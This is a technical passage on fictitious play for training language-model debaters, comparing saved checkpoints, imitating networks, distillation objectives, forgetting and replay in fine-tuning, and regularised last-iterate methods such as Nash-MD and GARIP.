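NFSP is less vulnerable because its opponents play their own average policy in 90% of games, so the misleading argument keeps appearing roughly in proportion to its share of the whole history. In the example, if the opponents' average-policy network were exact, about 90% of the recorded answers would be good, almost the same as for the true average. The match is this close partly by luck, but the bias does shrink as training goes on, because the opponents' average policy changes more slowly.

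To remove the bias, a developer can replay every checkpoint against the same opponents. A mixture of all past opponents is a sensible choice because it creates a wide range of situations. Opponents from round 300 don't exist when iterate 1 finishes training, so the developer has to save iterate 1 until the end. The final product then doesn't need many checkpoints, but the developer still has to store them during training.

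A developer who has deleted the checkpoints could instead give each recorded debate a weight that corrects for its opponent. The weight is the probability of the opponent's words under a common reference model, divided by their probability under the model that wrote them. This ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences compound. If the opponent gave each token 5% more probability than the reference model does, the weight after 200 tokens is about 1/17,000. A few debates would then have nearly all the weight, and the estimate would be too noisy to use.

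### Saved networks against an imitating network

Steinberger measured the error of imitation by running Deep CFR and Single Deep CFR on the same regret networks in a large poker game with five shared cards, so that both averaged the same iterates. Because Single Deep CFR has no averaging error, any difference comes from Deep CFR's buffer and average-policy network. Single Deep CFR won clearly throughout training, in matches of three million hands each.

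He also compared the move probabilities of the two strategies after 180 iterations. The table gives the sum of the absolute differences over the available moves.

| Decision in the hand | Mean difference | Situations measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.012 | 200,000 |
| 2nd | 0.013 | 100,000 |
| 3rd | 0.052 | 80,000 |
| 4th | 0.083 | 83,000 |
| 5th | 0.113 | 37,000 |
| 6th | 0.175 | 5,000 |

A difference of 0.175 means the network has shifted about 9% of the probability from some moves to others. The error probably grows because there are far more possible situations late in a hand, and the record has fewer examples of each. Later decisions also depend more on which iterates are likely to have reached that point, and the network has to infer this from the earlier moves.

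The hands came from games against an opponent who played at random. Steinberger says the agent should be comfortable in these situations, so the error against a skilled opponent could be larger.

In Leduc poker, Steinberger used networks with more parameters than the game has states and buffers that were large for a game of that size, yet drawing saved networks still gave lower exploitability than training one network to imitate the average. The two methods were closer in a version with twelve card ranks instead of three. He suggests that slightly wrong probabilities reveal less about a player's hand when more cards are possible.

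### From prediction error to lost debates

A poker hand has a few decisions, while a debater may write thousands of tokens. Pinsker's inequality gives a limit on how much the errors can matter. Let $P$ be the distribution of complete transcripts when the true average debates a certain opponent, and $Q$ the distribution when the imitating network takes its place. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event, including the event that the judge declares the debater the winner. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the KL divergence:

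$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

The opponent's tokens have the same probabilities in both cases and add nothing to the divergence. If the debater writes $n$ tokens, what is left is a sum over them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb E_P\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid h_k)\,\|\,\Pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_k)\big)\Big]=n\varepsilon$$

Here $h_k$ is the text before token $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is the mean error per token. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. The win probability therefore changes by at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon/2}$. For 2,000 tokens this gives:

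| Error per token (nats) | Error per debate (nats) | Largest change in win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

An error of 0.001 nats would usually count as an excellent fit, but the bound in the first row is vacuous, since no probability can change by more than 1. A sharper inequality by Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber gives 0.93, which is only slightly more useful.

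The bound may be too pessimistic if the errors only affect phrasing, but it is nearly exact when they all fall on one important choice. Suppose the true average gives the winning reply 50% of the time and the network gives it 40% of the time. This error amounts to 0.0204 nats per debate, or 0.00001 per token, and it reduces the win probability by 0.10, as in the third row.

The developer could not detect an error this small from the training loss, which is the sum of the error and an entropy of unknown size. In the earlier example, one debater usually makes strong claims and always quotes evidence, and the other does neither. A network that learned no connection between the opening and the quotation would have an extra loss of 0.37 nats per debate, or 0.00018 per token. It would lose 25% of its debates under the judge in that example, compared with 5% for the true average.

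With saved checkpoints, the developer could measure the error by computing the true average's probability for a text and comparing it with the network's. At an error of 0.02 nats per debate, the log ratio of the two probabilities has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so 10,000 debates are enough to measure the error to within about a tenth of its value.

However, $\varepsilon$ is an average over the situations that one opponent creates, and another opponent can steer the debate towards situations that the network has learned badly. Suppose one kind of objection occurs in 0.1% of the test debates, and the true average answers it well 90% of the time but the network only 1% of the time. This adds only 0.0038 nats per debate, and the bound limits the change in win probability to 0.04. An opponent who raises the objection in every debate would get a good answer 1% of the time instead of 90%.

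Reinforcement learning is well suited to finding such weaknesses, so a low error on held-out debates is weak evidence of low exploitability. As with deleted checkpoints, a more informative test is to train a new opponent against the network and then play that opponent against the full checkpoint mixture.

### Distillation on the student's own text

A network that learns only from its teachers' text may have trouble with its own mistakes. After an odd sentence that no teacher would have written, it has to continue from a text unlike anything in its training data. On-policy distillation tries to prevent this by having the student write the text and a teacher score each token. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the usual objective, in which $h_k$ now comes from the student:

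$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\Pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_k\mathrm{KL}\big(\Pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_k)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid h_k)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reverse KL divergence, with the student first. Cross-entropy training minimises the forward KL divergence, with the teacher first.

Recent systems with several teachers assign one to each prompt. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), three teachers come from the same nine-billion-parameter model as the student, and a label on each prompt determines which one scores the answer. The prompt therefore identifies the teacher to imitate. In fictitious play, by contrast, all past iterates are teachers for the same prompt.

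An obvious adaptation would be to draw a past checkpoint at random for each debate and let it score what the student writes. But this teaches the wrong strategy. The student doesn't know which checkpoint is scoring it, so it minimises the average over all of them. For complete speeches $y$, that average is

$$\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_t)=\sum_y\Pi_\theta(y)\Big[\log\Pi_\theta(y)-\sum_t w_t\log\pi_t(y)\Big]=\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{geo}})-\log Z$$

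where $\pi_{\text{geo}}(y)=\frac1Z\prod_t\pi_t(y)^{w_t}$. The constant $Z$ doesn't depend on the student, so the best student plays the normalised geometric mean, not the mixture. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves this for complete texts and derives the matching probabilities for each token. They take into account how much the teachers will agree about the rest of the text. The weights of the teachers depend only on the prompt, whereas the true average has to update them with every token. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) gives the corresponding result for a single token, which applies when training ignores the effect of a token on later ones.

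The difference matters in the example with debaters A and B. To avoid zero probabilities, suppose that A quotes evidence 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. The product of the two debaters' probabilities is the same for all four ways the debate can go, so the geometric mean gives each way 25%. This is the same as the move-by-move average, which makes an unsupported strong claim five times as often as the true mixture does.

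*DemoPSD* (2026) uses a geometric mixture to combine a student with a teacher that has extra information. The mixture suppresses tokens that only one of the two supports, which makes the training target sharper and more coherent. But in fictitious play, the average must preserve moves that only some iterates support.

Switching to the forward KL divergence does not correct the average if the checkpoint is drawn independently of the student's text, because its weight stays at $w_t$ however unlikely it was to have produced that text. The minimiser at each token is then the $w_t$-weighted mean of the checkpoints' probabilities, which is the move-by-move average again. One correct method is to run all the checkpoints on the student's text, calculate the posterior weights $P(t\mid h)$, and use them to combine the predictions into $\bar\pi(\cdot\mid h)$ before taking the divergence.

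| Who writes the text | How the teachers score it | Divergence | Strategy learned with a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A randomly drawn iterate | The same iterate supplies the target | Forward | True average |
| Student | One random iterate | Forward, with the text held fixed | Move-by-move average |
| Student | One random iterate | Reverse | Geometric mean |
| Student | All iterates, combined by posterior weight | Either | True average |

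If the iterates write alike, the last method needs nearly every checkpoint for each training text, because few of them have negligible posterior weight.

The choice of divergence still matters if the student can't fit the average perfectly. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes forward KL as covering all the continuations that are plausible under the teacher, while reverse KL can concentrate on some of them. Suppose the average consists of ten equally likely iterates, no two of which ever write the same speech, and the student imitates nine perfectly but omits the tenth. The reverse divergence is $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105 nats per speech, while the forward divergence is infinite. Forward KL is the safer choice here because the missing iterate may be the only one that still uses an old trick.

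### Summarising past strategies in words

*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no training. Each strategy is a written plan for a game, with sections such as opening principles and endgame rules. A language model with fixed weights first writes a plan for each player. In every later round, it summarises each player's past plans in a single text, then writes each player a new plan meant to beat the opponent's summary. After four rounds, the method returns a final summary for each player.

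The summary replaces the average strategy. Its prompt requires one plan that represents a uniform mixture of the past plans. This plan should keep their shared principles and recurring tactics, without copying any one plan or inventing new tactics.

Shen and colleagues tested the method in ten games, including Connect Four, Kuhn poker and liar's dice, and in three kinds of negotiation. The language model that wrote the method's plans also played the matches by following them. To measure robustness, they froze a plan and let an attacker rewrite its own plan over ten rounds of four matches each. The frozen plan's score is its lowest result in any round, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

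The method scored 0.421 on average (standard error 0.018). A version without summaries, in which each player responds to the opponent's latest plan and the last plan is the result, scored 0.374 (standard error 0.014). The difference is about twice its own standard error. The best competing method, which reasons explicitly about what the opponent will do, scored 0.369. In a tournament between all the methods, the version with summaries scored 0.533, the competing method 0.527, and the version without summaries 0.491.

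The iterated prisoner's dilemma was a large exception, where the version without summaries had a robustness of 0.469 and the version with them only 0.125. Shen and colleagues explain that betrayal is always the better move in a single round, so responding to the latest plan quickly leads to constant betrayal, which no one can exploit. Excluding this scenario increases the difference in average robustness from 0.047 to about 0.08.

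The tournament results also varied by type of game. The method did best in games with chance or hidden information and fell short in games such as Nim and Connect Four, where both players see everything and nothing is random. A debate with alternating speeches has the same structure as those games, although judging it is much less clear-cut.

Removing the summaries removes the whole history, so the comparison shows that some memory of past plans helps, but it does not test whether following a summary produces the same play as the mixture. A plan that combines "open strongly and quote evidence" with "open mildly and do not quote" could easily lose the link between how to open and whether to quote. The instruction to keep what the plans share may also push the summary towards moves they agree on, as a geometric mean does.

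The mixture itself would be easy to test here. The plans are short texts, so a developer could store all of them and draw one at random for each match, both for the opponent during training and for the final result. Comparing this version with the summaries would measure how much summarising weakens play, if at all.

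## Updating the imitating network without forgetting

Each round of fictitious play trains against the latest average, so a developer who stores the average in a network may have to update that network hundreds of times. Each update can start from the original model or from the previous round's network.

### Refitting from scratch or continuing

To refit in round $t$, the developer takes the language model as it was before any debate training and trains it on the play of all $t$ rounds. Nothing from earlier fits remains in the weights, so forgetting can't build up. But the total amount of training grows with the square of the number of rounds:

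$$1+2+\dots+T=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

If each round ends with a refit that makes one pass over all the play so far, a run of 300 rounds requires training on 45,150 rounds' worth of play, about 150 times as much as the run produced. A run twice as long requires about four times as much training.

With a capped buffer, the total data used across all refits eventually grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If a reservoir has room for 100 rounds of play, the refits in a 300-round run process 25,050 rounds of data, which saves less than half compared with an uncapped buffer. Over 3,000 rounds, they process about 295,000 rounds of data instead of 4.5 million. However, the reservoir introduces sampling error.

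Refitting less often also helps. If the developer refits only when the record has grown by a tenth, all the refits in the first 300 rounds together cover at most 3,300 rounds' worth of play, or 11 times the final record. Between refits, the opponent lacks the newest iterates, which should have up to 9% of the weight in the average. This gap doesn't shrink as training continues unless the developer gradually lowers the threshold for refitting.

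Continuing from the last network takes the same amount of compute in every round. NFSP starts its average-policy network from random weights once, then keeps updating it from the reservoir. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2018) also continues from the last network but keeps no record of old play. Its network predicts the reach-weighted sum of each move's past probabilities. In each iteration, the training target is the old network's prediction plus the newest term. Play visits only a small part of the game in each iteration, so training starts from the previous parameters to keep the network from forgetting the rest. The network therefore begins each update with its old values, but the loss has no term to preserve them as the shared weights change.

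In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches at large scale in ordinary language modelling. They trained models with three billion parameters on web pages from 114 monthly collections, released to the model one at a time. Seven models retrained from scratch, about one every two years, used 1.16 trillion tokens in total. A single model that continued training from month to month nearly matched them on held-out text with 2.6 times less compute. It needed a learning rate that fell from month to month and a fixed share of older pages in each month's training. Without the older pages, it forgot much of what it had learned from the early collections.

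### The weights that a constant step size gives

An exact running average moves by a step of $1/t$, which shrinks as the run goes on. A developer who updates the network in the same way every round may end up with a constant step $\alpha$ instead. In a one-move game, the update is then

$$\bar p_t=(1-\alpha)\,\bar p_{t-1}+\alpha\,p_t$$

Each later update multiplies an iterate's weight by $1-\alpha$, so an iterate from $j$ rounds ago has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^j$. (The first iterate has $(1-\alpha)^{t-1}$, because the average starts there.) The latest $m$ iterates together have

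$$\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\alpha(1-\alpha)^j=1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

With a step of $\alpha=0.1$, the latest 22 iterates carry 90% of the weight, since $0.9^{22}\approx0.098$. In round 300, the iterate from round 100 has a weight of about $7\times10^{-11}$, whereas plain averaging would give it 1/300. The effective sample size is $(2-\alpha)/\alpha=19$, so the average is about as broad as an equal mixture of 19 iterates, no matter how long the run is.

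Exploitability levelled off in the constant-step test that Heinrich and Silver cite in support of exponential sampling. Smaller steps slowed early progress but led to lower final exploitability, and with the usual step of $1/T$ exploitability kept falling. In a separate test, they added random errors to the best responses. The errors slowed progress, but exploitability kept falling at every error level they tried. Fictitious play was thus hurt less by noisy best responses than by an average that kept discarding older strategies.

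A step of 1 discards all earlier strategies. Each player then responds only to the opponent's latest strategy, a procedure called iterated best response. In rock-paper-scissors, it cycles through the three moves forever. Heinrich and Silver note that it reaches an equilibrium in finite zero-sum games with perfect information. It works there because an exact best response is optimal at every position, including those that play never reaches. The last moves become correct first, then the moves before them, and so on back to the start. This argument doesn't show that a large step is safe for debates with alternating speeches, even if they are games of this kind, because a language model trained on a sample of debates doesn't learn the best reply at positions it never sees.

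### When the memory is shorter than a cycle

In the rock-paper-scissors example, runs last 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on, so the first $j$ runs take $j^2$ rounds. A run that ends in round $t$ therefore lasts $2\sqrt t-1$ rounds, and the three-run cycle ending there lasts $6\sqrt t-9$. The table covers more rounds of the same game. Each row shows the end of a run of scissors, and the last two columns compare the true average with one that uses a constant step of 0.1 on the same moves.

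| Round | Length of the run | Length of the last cycle | Scissors in the true average | Scissors with step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 11 | 27 | 44% | 71% |
| 144 | 23 | 63 | 39% | 91% |
| 900 | 59 | 171 | 36% | 99.8% |
| 90,000 | 599 | 1,791 | 34% | 100% |

A memory of $m$ rounds covers a full cycle only until about round $((m+9)/6)^2$, which is round 27 for a memory of 22 rounds and round 28,000 for a memory of 1,000. In harder games, the cycles outgrow a fixed memory sooner. In the ten-move game that Wang used against Karlin's conjecture, nine of the moves form three groups, each a copy of rock-paper-scissors. Around round 1.2 million, play stays inside one group for about 116,000 rounds before moving to the next.

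If the average with step 0.1 serves as the training opponent, the learner in round 901 faces almost nothing but scissors, as it would with a sliding window. Later rounds also change because the players now respond to this short memory instead of the full history. Starting from rock, the cycle shrinks until it fits inside the memory, and the runs settle at four rounds each. The opponent never becomes balanced, and from then on exploitability moves between 0.24 and 0.33, a range that plain fictitious play has dropped below by round 36.

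In debate, a short memory could cause the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which debaters forget how to answer dishonest arguments and then lose to them. Win rates against recent opponents could look good throughout this cycle.

### Forgetting inside the network

This kind of recency bias is a fault in how the developer weights past play, but forgetting can happen even when those weights are uniform. Each gradient step uses a small batch of text but changes parameters that the network also uses for everything else. If new steps overwrite old behaviour faster than old examples restore it, the network drifts from the average in its training data.

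Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a model small enough to solve. The learner already knows an old distribution and a new one exactly, and has to learn only the weight $\beta$ of the old one. If the two never produce the same output and all training data are new, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_\beta)=\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

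This is smallest at $\beta=0$. Training therefore removes the old behaviour from the mixture, even though the learner still has a perfect copy of it. If a share $\lambda$ of the data is old, the best weight is $\beta=\lambda$.

In fictitious play, the old distribution is the average so far and the new one is the latest iterate. The old distribution's correct share in round $t$ is $(t-1)/t$, or 99% in round 100. Suppose a developer always uses half old and half new data instead, and trains to convergence. If the old data come from the full record, the latest iterate gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally. If they come from a frozen copy of the previous network, the error compounds, because that copy already has half its weight on the previous iterate. This is equivalent to averaging with a constant step of 0.5, which puts 94% of the weight on the latest four iterates.

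Li, Armandpour and colleagues tested both kinds of share on web pages. Giving the newest month $1/t$ of the training, so that all months counted equally, made the model much worse on new text as the number of months grew. This is a serious fault in a model meant to keep up with the news, but it matters less for an average strategy, in which the newest iterate should have only $1/t$ of the weight.

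### Forgetting in fine-tuned language models

The direct measurements of forgetting in language models concern skills. Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) trained models with one to eight billion parameters on one task and tested them on others, including mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests. They trained one group by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and another by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points.

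| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
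| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training text comes from. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own current answers. The model also forgot much less in supervised training when it wrote fresh answers to train on at the start of each pass through the data.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same gap with a three-billion-parameter model. Of the quantities they tested, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models and 96% in a small image-labelling problem. The relation did not always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If it holds for debaters, best responses that differ sharply from the average would cause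 the most forgetting, and fictitious play produces such responses by design.

These results suggest that the average-policy network is prone to forgetting, because it learns by supervised training on text that other networks wrote. But Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that supervised training is at fault. They repeated the general-knowledge experiment on the Llama model with different learning rates and batch sizes. One supervised setting matched reinforcement learning on the trained task with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a test on using software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches led to scores 1 point lower on the new task and 9 points higher on the old ones. With settings chosen for both gain and retention, supervised training on chemistry questions gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4. On bar-exam questions it gained 23.3 points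 but still lost 9.9, while a method that trains on the model's own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

Aggressive settings therefore caused much, but not all, of the forgetting in the earlier comparisons. Joshi and colleagues also trained one model on three tasks in succession without severe forgetting, but a small loss per round could add up over 300 rounds of self-play.

All these studies measure lost skills, but an average-policy network can keep every skill and still lose part of the strategy mixture. It might be able to produce an old iterate's argument when prompted, yet never choose it in a debate. Benchmark accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't measure how often the model picks one good argument over another.

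### Replay and self-generated text

Replay means mixing old examples into new training. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on four tasks in succession, such as adding and sorting digits. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. Forgetting disappeared when they froze a copy of the model before each new task, had it write examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed these into the training. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that even a replay share of 10% preserved a substantial amount of earlier knowledge. A little practice may be enough to retain a fact, but in a mixture of policies, a 10% share of old data would leave the latest iterate with 90% of the weight if training converged.

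Replay also allows faster training. Marek and colleagues found that low learning rates reduce forgetting but need proportionally more steps, while replay allowed high rates without much forgetting. Replay could not help a network with no spare capacity. A six-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. An average-policy network may approach this limit if the iterates keep adding new arguments.

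Self-generated replay would let a developer update the average without storing transcripts. In round $t$, the previous network would write a share $(t-1)/t$ of the debates and the newest iterate the rest. The danger is that each network copies a copy. Suppose every fit adds an error of at most $\delta$, measured as the total variation distance between distributions of complete debates against a fixed opponent. The error $E_t$ then satisfies

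$$E_t\le\frac{t-1}{t}E_{t-1}+\delta\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad E_t\le\frac{t+1}{2}\,\delta$$

With $\delta=0.001$, the bound after 300 rounds is 0.15. Real errors may partly cancel, but experiments with four tasks can't show how they behave over hundreds of updates. Training on recorded debates from the iterates themselves avoids the problem, because each fit uses the original text.

### Testing the likelihood of each past iterate

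Ordinary training statistics don't reliably reveal forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and how far the parameters had moved, and neither distinguished the runs that forgot badly from those that didn't.

A direct test is to measure how likely the network finds the play of each past iterate. While iterate $s$ is still loaded, the developer has it play some extra debates against a common set of opponents, keeps them out of all training, and saves the log-probability that the iterate gave to its own words. After any later round $t$, the developer computes the same quantity for the average-policy network $\Pi_t$ and takes the mean difference:

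$$D_t(s)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_s}\big[\ln\pi_s(y)-\ln\Pi_t(y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is everything the debater writes in one debate, with the opponent's words given. The true average includes iterate $s$ with weight $1/t$, so it gives $y$ a probability of at least $\pi_s(y)/t$. Its $D_t(s)$ is therefore at most $\ln t$, which is 5.7 nats in round 300, however long the debates are. A network whose $D_t(s)$ is well above this limit doesn't represent iterate $s$ properly.

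If the iterates never write the same debate, $D_t(s)$ is minus the logarithm of the weight that a mixture gives to iterate $s$. With a constant step of 0.1, an iterate from 200 rounds ago would score about 23 nats. Similar iterates write some of the same debates, and their weights add together on those debates, so they score below 5.7 nats under the true average. A developer who has kept the checkpoints can calculate the exact value to expect.

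The pattern of scores across iterates helps to locate the fault. High scores for all iterates suggest a poor fit in general. If the scores rise with the iterate's age, the developer should count the round labels in the training data. Too few old debates mean the data is biased towards recent rounds, while correct proportions suggest that the network is forgetting. Li, Armandpour and colleagues used a similar grid for web text, testing the model from each month on held-out pages from every month.

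*Replay on Demand* (2026) uses a related signal during training, the rise in a model's loss on old text since the start, and replays old text in response. This reduced forgetting substantially compared with no replay, but the method can react only to forgetting that raises the loss on the text it has. The test for debaters has the same weakness, because held-out debates can miss a rare trick just as a buffer can. The held-out set should therefore include debates chosen because the trick appears in them. The developer should score these separately, since they aren't a representative sample of the iterate's normal play and the limit of $\ln t$ doesn't apply to them.

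## Methods that try to do without a stored average

Some learning methods aim for last-iterate convergence, in which the newest policy itself approaches equilibrium. A developer could then release the newest network and delete the rest. For each method, it matters what the developer still has to store, which equilibrium the policy approaches, and whether the guarantee holds for neural networks.

### Pulling the policy towards a reference

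In plain self-play, the policy tends to circle around the equilibrium. Regularised methods add a penalty for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which turns the circle into an inward spiral. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the update of one such method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD):

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\,q_t(a)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big]$$

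Here $q_t(a)$ is the expected payoff of move $a$, $\tau$ sets the strength of the pull, and the last term keeps each update small. The developer stores only the current policy and the reference.

The drawback is that the policy approaches the equilibrium of an altered game, in which players are penalized for deviating from the reference policy. For example, suppose the reference policy in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 80% of the time and the other two moves 10% each, and a draw counts as half a win. With $\tau=0.1$, the altered game's equilibrium plays rock 39%, paper 42% and scissors 19% of the time, and an opponent who always plays paper scores 60% against it. With $\tau=0.01$, the shares are 33%, 35% and 32%, and the same opponent scores 50.7%.

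Reducing $\tau$ removes most of the error but slows learning. Cai and colleagues review two ways to reduce $\tau$. If the developer fixes a small $\tau$ based on the planned length of the run, exploitability after $T$ rounds falls almost as fast as $1/T$, but the guarantee covers only the final round. This guarantee is weak because any method with a good average could meet it by playing that average in the final round. If $\tau$ shrinks during training, the guarantee covers every round, but the known rate is about $T^{-1/4}$, so halving exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds.

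### Nash-MD for language models

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) applies regularisation to a game in which two players respond to the same prompt. Each player writes one response without seeing the other's, and tries to write the preferred one. A preference model estimates $\mathcal P(y\succ y')$, the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to $y'$.

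In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, which is usually the model before this training:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\tau}$$

The next policy raises the probability of responses that do well against this opponent:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta_t\,\mathcal P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big)$$

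With step sizes $\eta_t=2/(\tau(t+2))$, the last iterate approaches the equilibrium $\pi^*_\tau$ of the regularised game:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

For $\tau=0.1$, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds. For $\tau=0.01$, it takes about eight million.

Nash-MD seems to need no history, but its update can be expanded to show where the history goes. Starting from round 0, the policy after round $T$ is

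$$\pi_{T+1}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\tau\,\mathcal P(y\succ\bar\pi_T)\Big),\qquad \bar\pi_T=\sum_{s=0}^{T}\frac{2(s+1)}{(T+1)(T+2)}\,\tilde\pi_s$$

This is a softened best response to the linearly weighted average of all past opponents. Nash-MD can discard those opponents because it needs only each response's average success against them, which the current policy's log-probabilities already contain. Later rounds update that value exactly in a table, but in a network it depends on weights that every later update changes, so the forgetting that affects an average-policy network could also happen here.

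The reference also limits what the policy can learn, because a strong pull toward it would keep a good but unusual argument rare. At the regularised equilibrium, a response that wins 10 percentage points more often than the alternatives has its odds under the reference multiplied by $e^{0.1/\tau}$. If the reference makes a certain argument once in a million responses, the rate rises to about three in a million with $\tau=0.1$ and to about 2% with $\tau=0.01$.

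The theorem covers exact probabilities for whole responses. The version for language models differs from it in several ways:

- It mixes the two models' probabilities token by token, which gives a different distribution over whole responses. Munos and colleagues leave the size of the difference to future work.
- It takes one gradient step per round instead of solving for the next policy.
- It keeps the mixing weight $\beta$ constant and sets it separately from $\tau$.

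Munos and colleagues tested this version on summarising Reddit posts, with a larger language model as the judge. With $\beta=0.125$, the judge preferred its summaries in 59% of comparisons with plain self-play and 84% of comparisons with a model trained only against the original model. With $\beta=0.75$, it won 31% of comparisons with self-play. They also tried a method inspired by fictitious play, in which the opponent uses an exponential average of past network weights. The best Nash-MD model beat both the last iterate and the weight average from this method.

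Munos and colleagues used the same training settings throughout and did not intend to rank the methods. They compared the trained models only against each other and did not train a new opponent to exploit the Nash-MD model, so the experiment does not measure how exploitable that model is.

A debate with several turns needs a further extension. According to Munos and colleagues, Lior Shani and others have proved last-iterate convergence for a multi-turn method, but the speed of convergence depends on the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any response, which is close to zero for long speeches.

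### Moving the reference

A reference that follows the policy can remove the error without weakening the pull. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, periodically replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, uses the policy's own running average instead. In the version for small games, each round makes a learning step to $p_{t+1/2}$ by optimistic multiplicative weights, a method that uses the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. It then moves part of the way to the average:

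$$p_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,p_{t+1/2}+\beta\,\bar p_t$$

When the policy stops changing, its average converges to it and the pull disappears. Any resting point that uses every move is therefore an equilibrium of the original game. Savcı proves that the last iterate converges if it starts close enough to such an equilibrium, and conjectures that it also converges from other starting points when $\beta$ is small. In larger games with a larger $\beta$, the policy and its average sometimes converged to each other too early, leaving exploitability at about 0.1.

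The table gives exploitability after 5,000 steps with each method's default settings, averaged over ten runs. The fictitious play figures are evidently for its average strategy, since its last iterate in rock-paper-scissors is a single move.

| Game | GARIP | R-NaD | MMD | Fictitious play | Plain self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0000 | 0.0247 | 1.999 |
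| Random, 10 × 10 moves | 0.0028 | 0.0944 | 0.1207 | 0.0283 | 2.522 |
| Random, 12 × 6 moves | 0.0052 | 0.0617 | 0.1400 | 0.0169 | 2.101 |

MMD does well in rock-paper-scissors because its uniform reference happens to be the equilibrium. In the random games, it stops at the altered equilibrium. The gap between GARIP and R-NaD depends on the default settings, and Savcı reports that the two tie when both are tuned.

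For neural networks, GARIP stores an exponential average of the network's weights, so it needs two networks in memory, however long the run. This weight average is not the average strategy, and the convergence proof does not apply to it. It also mostly reflects recent policies, since with the default step of 0.01 it lags about 100 updates behind the current policy.

Training fails when the lag is too long, because the reference pulls the policy back to an outdated strategy. R-NaD's lag grows from zero until the next replacement, so replacing the reference every 200 updates gives an average lag of 100 but a maximum of nearly 200. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid, R-NaD with the 200-update interval produced an exploitable policy in 10 of 40 runs, while GARIP with its default setting did so in none. Replacing R-NaD's reference every 100 updates also avoided the failures.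 Across all the settings tested, 25% of GARIP runs and 32% of R-NaD runs failed, a difference that could be due to chance.

The Coin Game also gives some evidence on whether the opponent has to be an average. With a moving reference, training against the current policy gave about the same result as training against an averaged opponent. Without a reference, training against an averaged opponent did no better than plain self-play.

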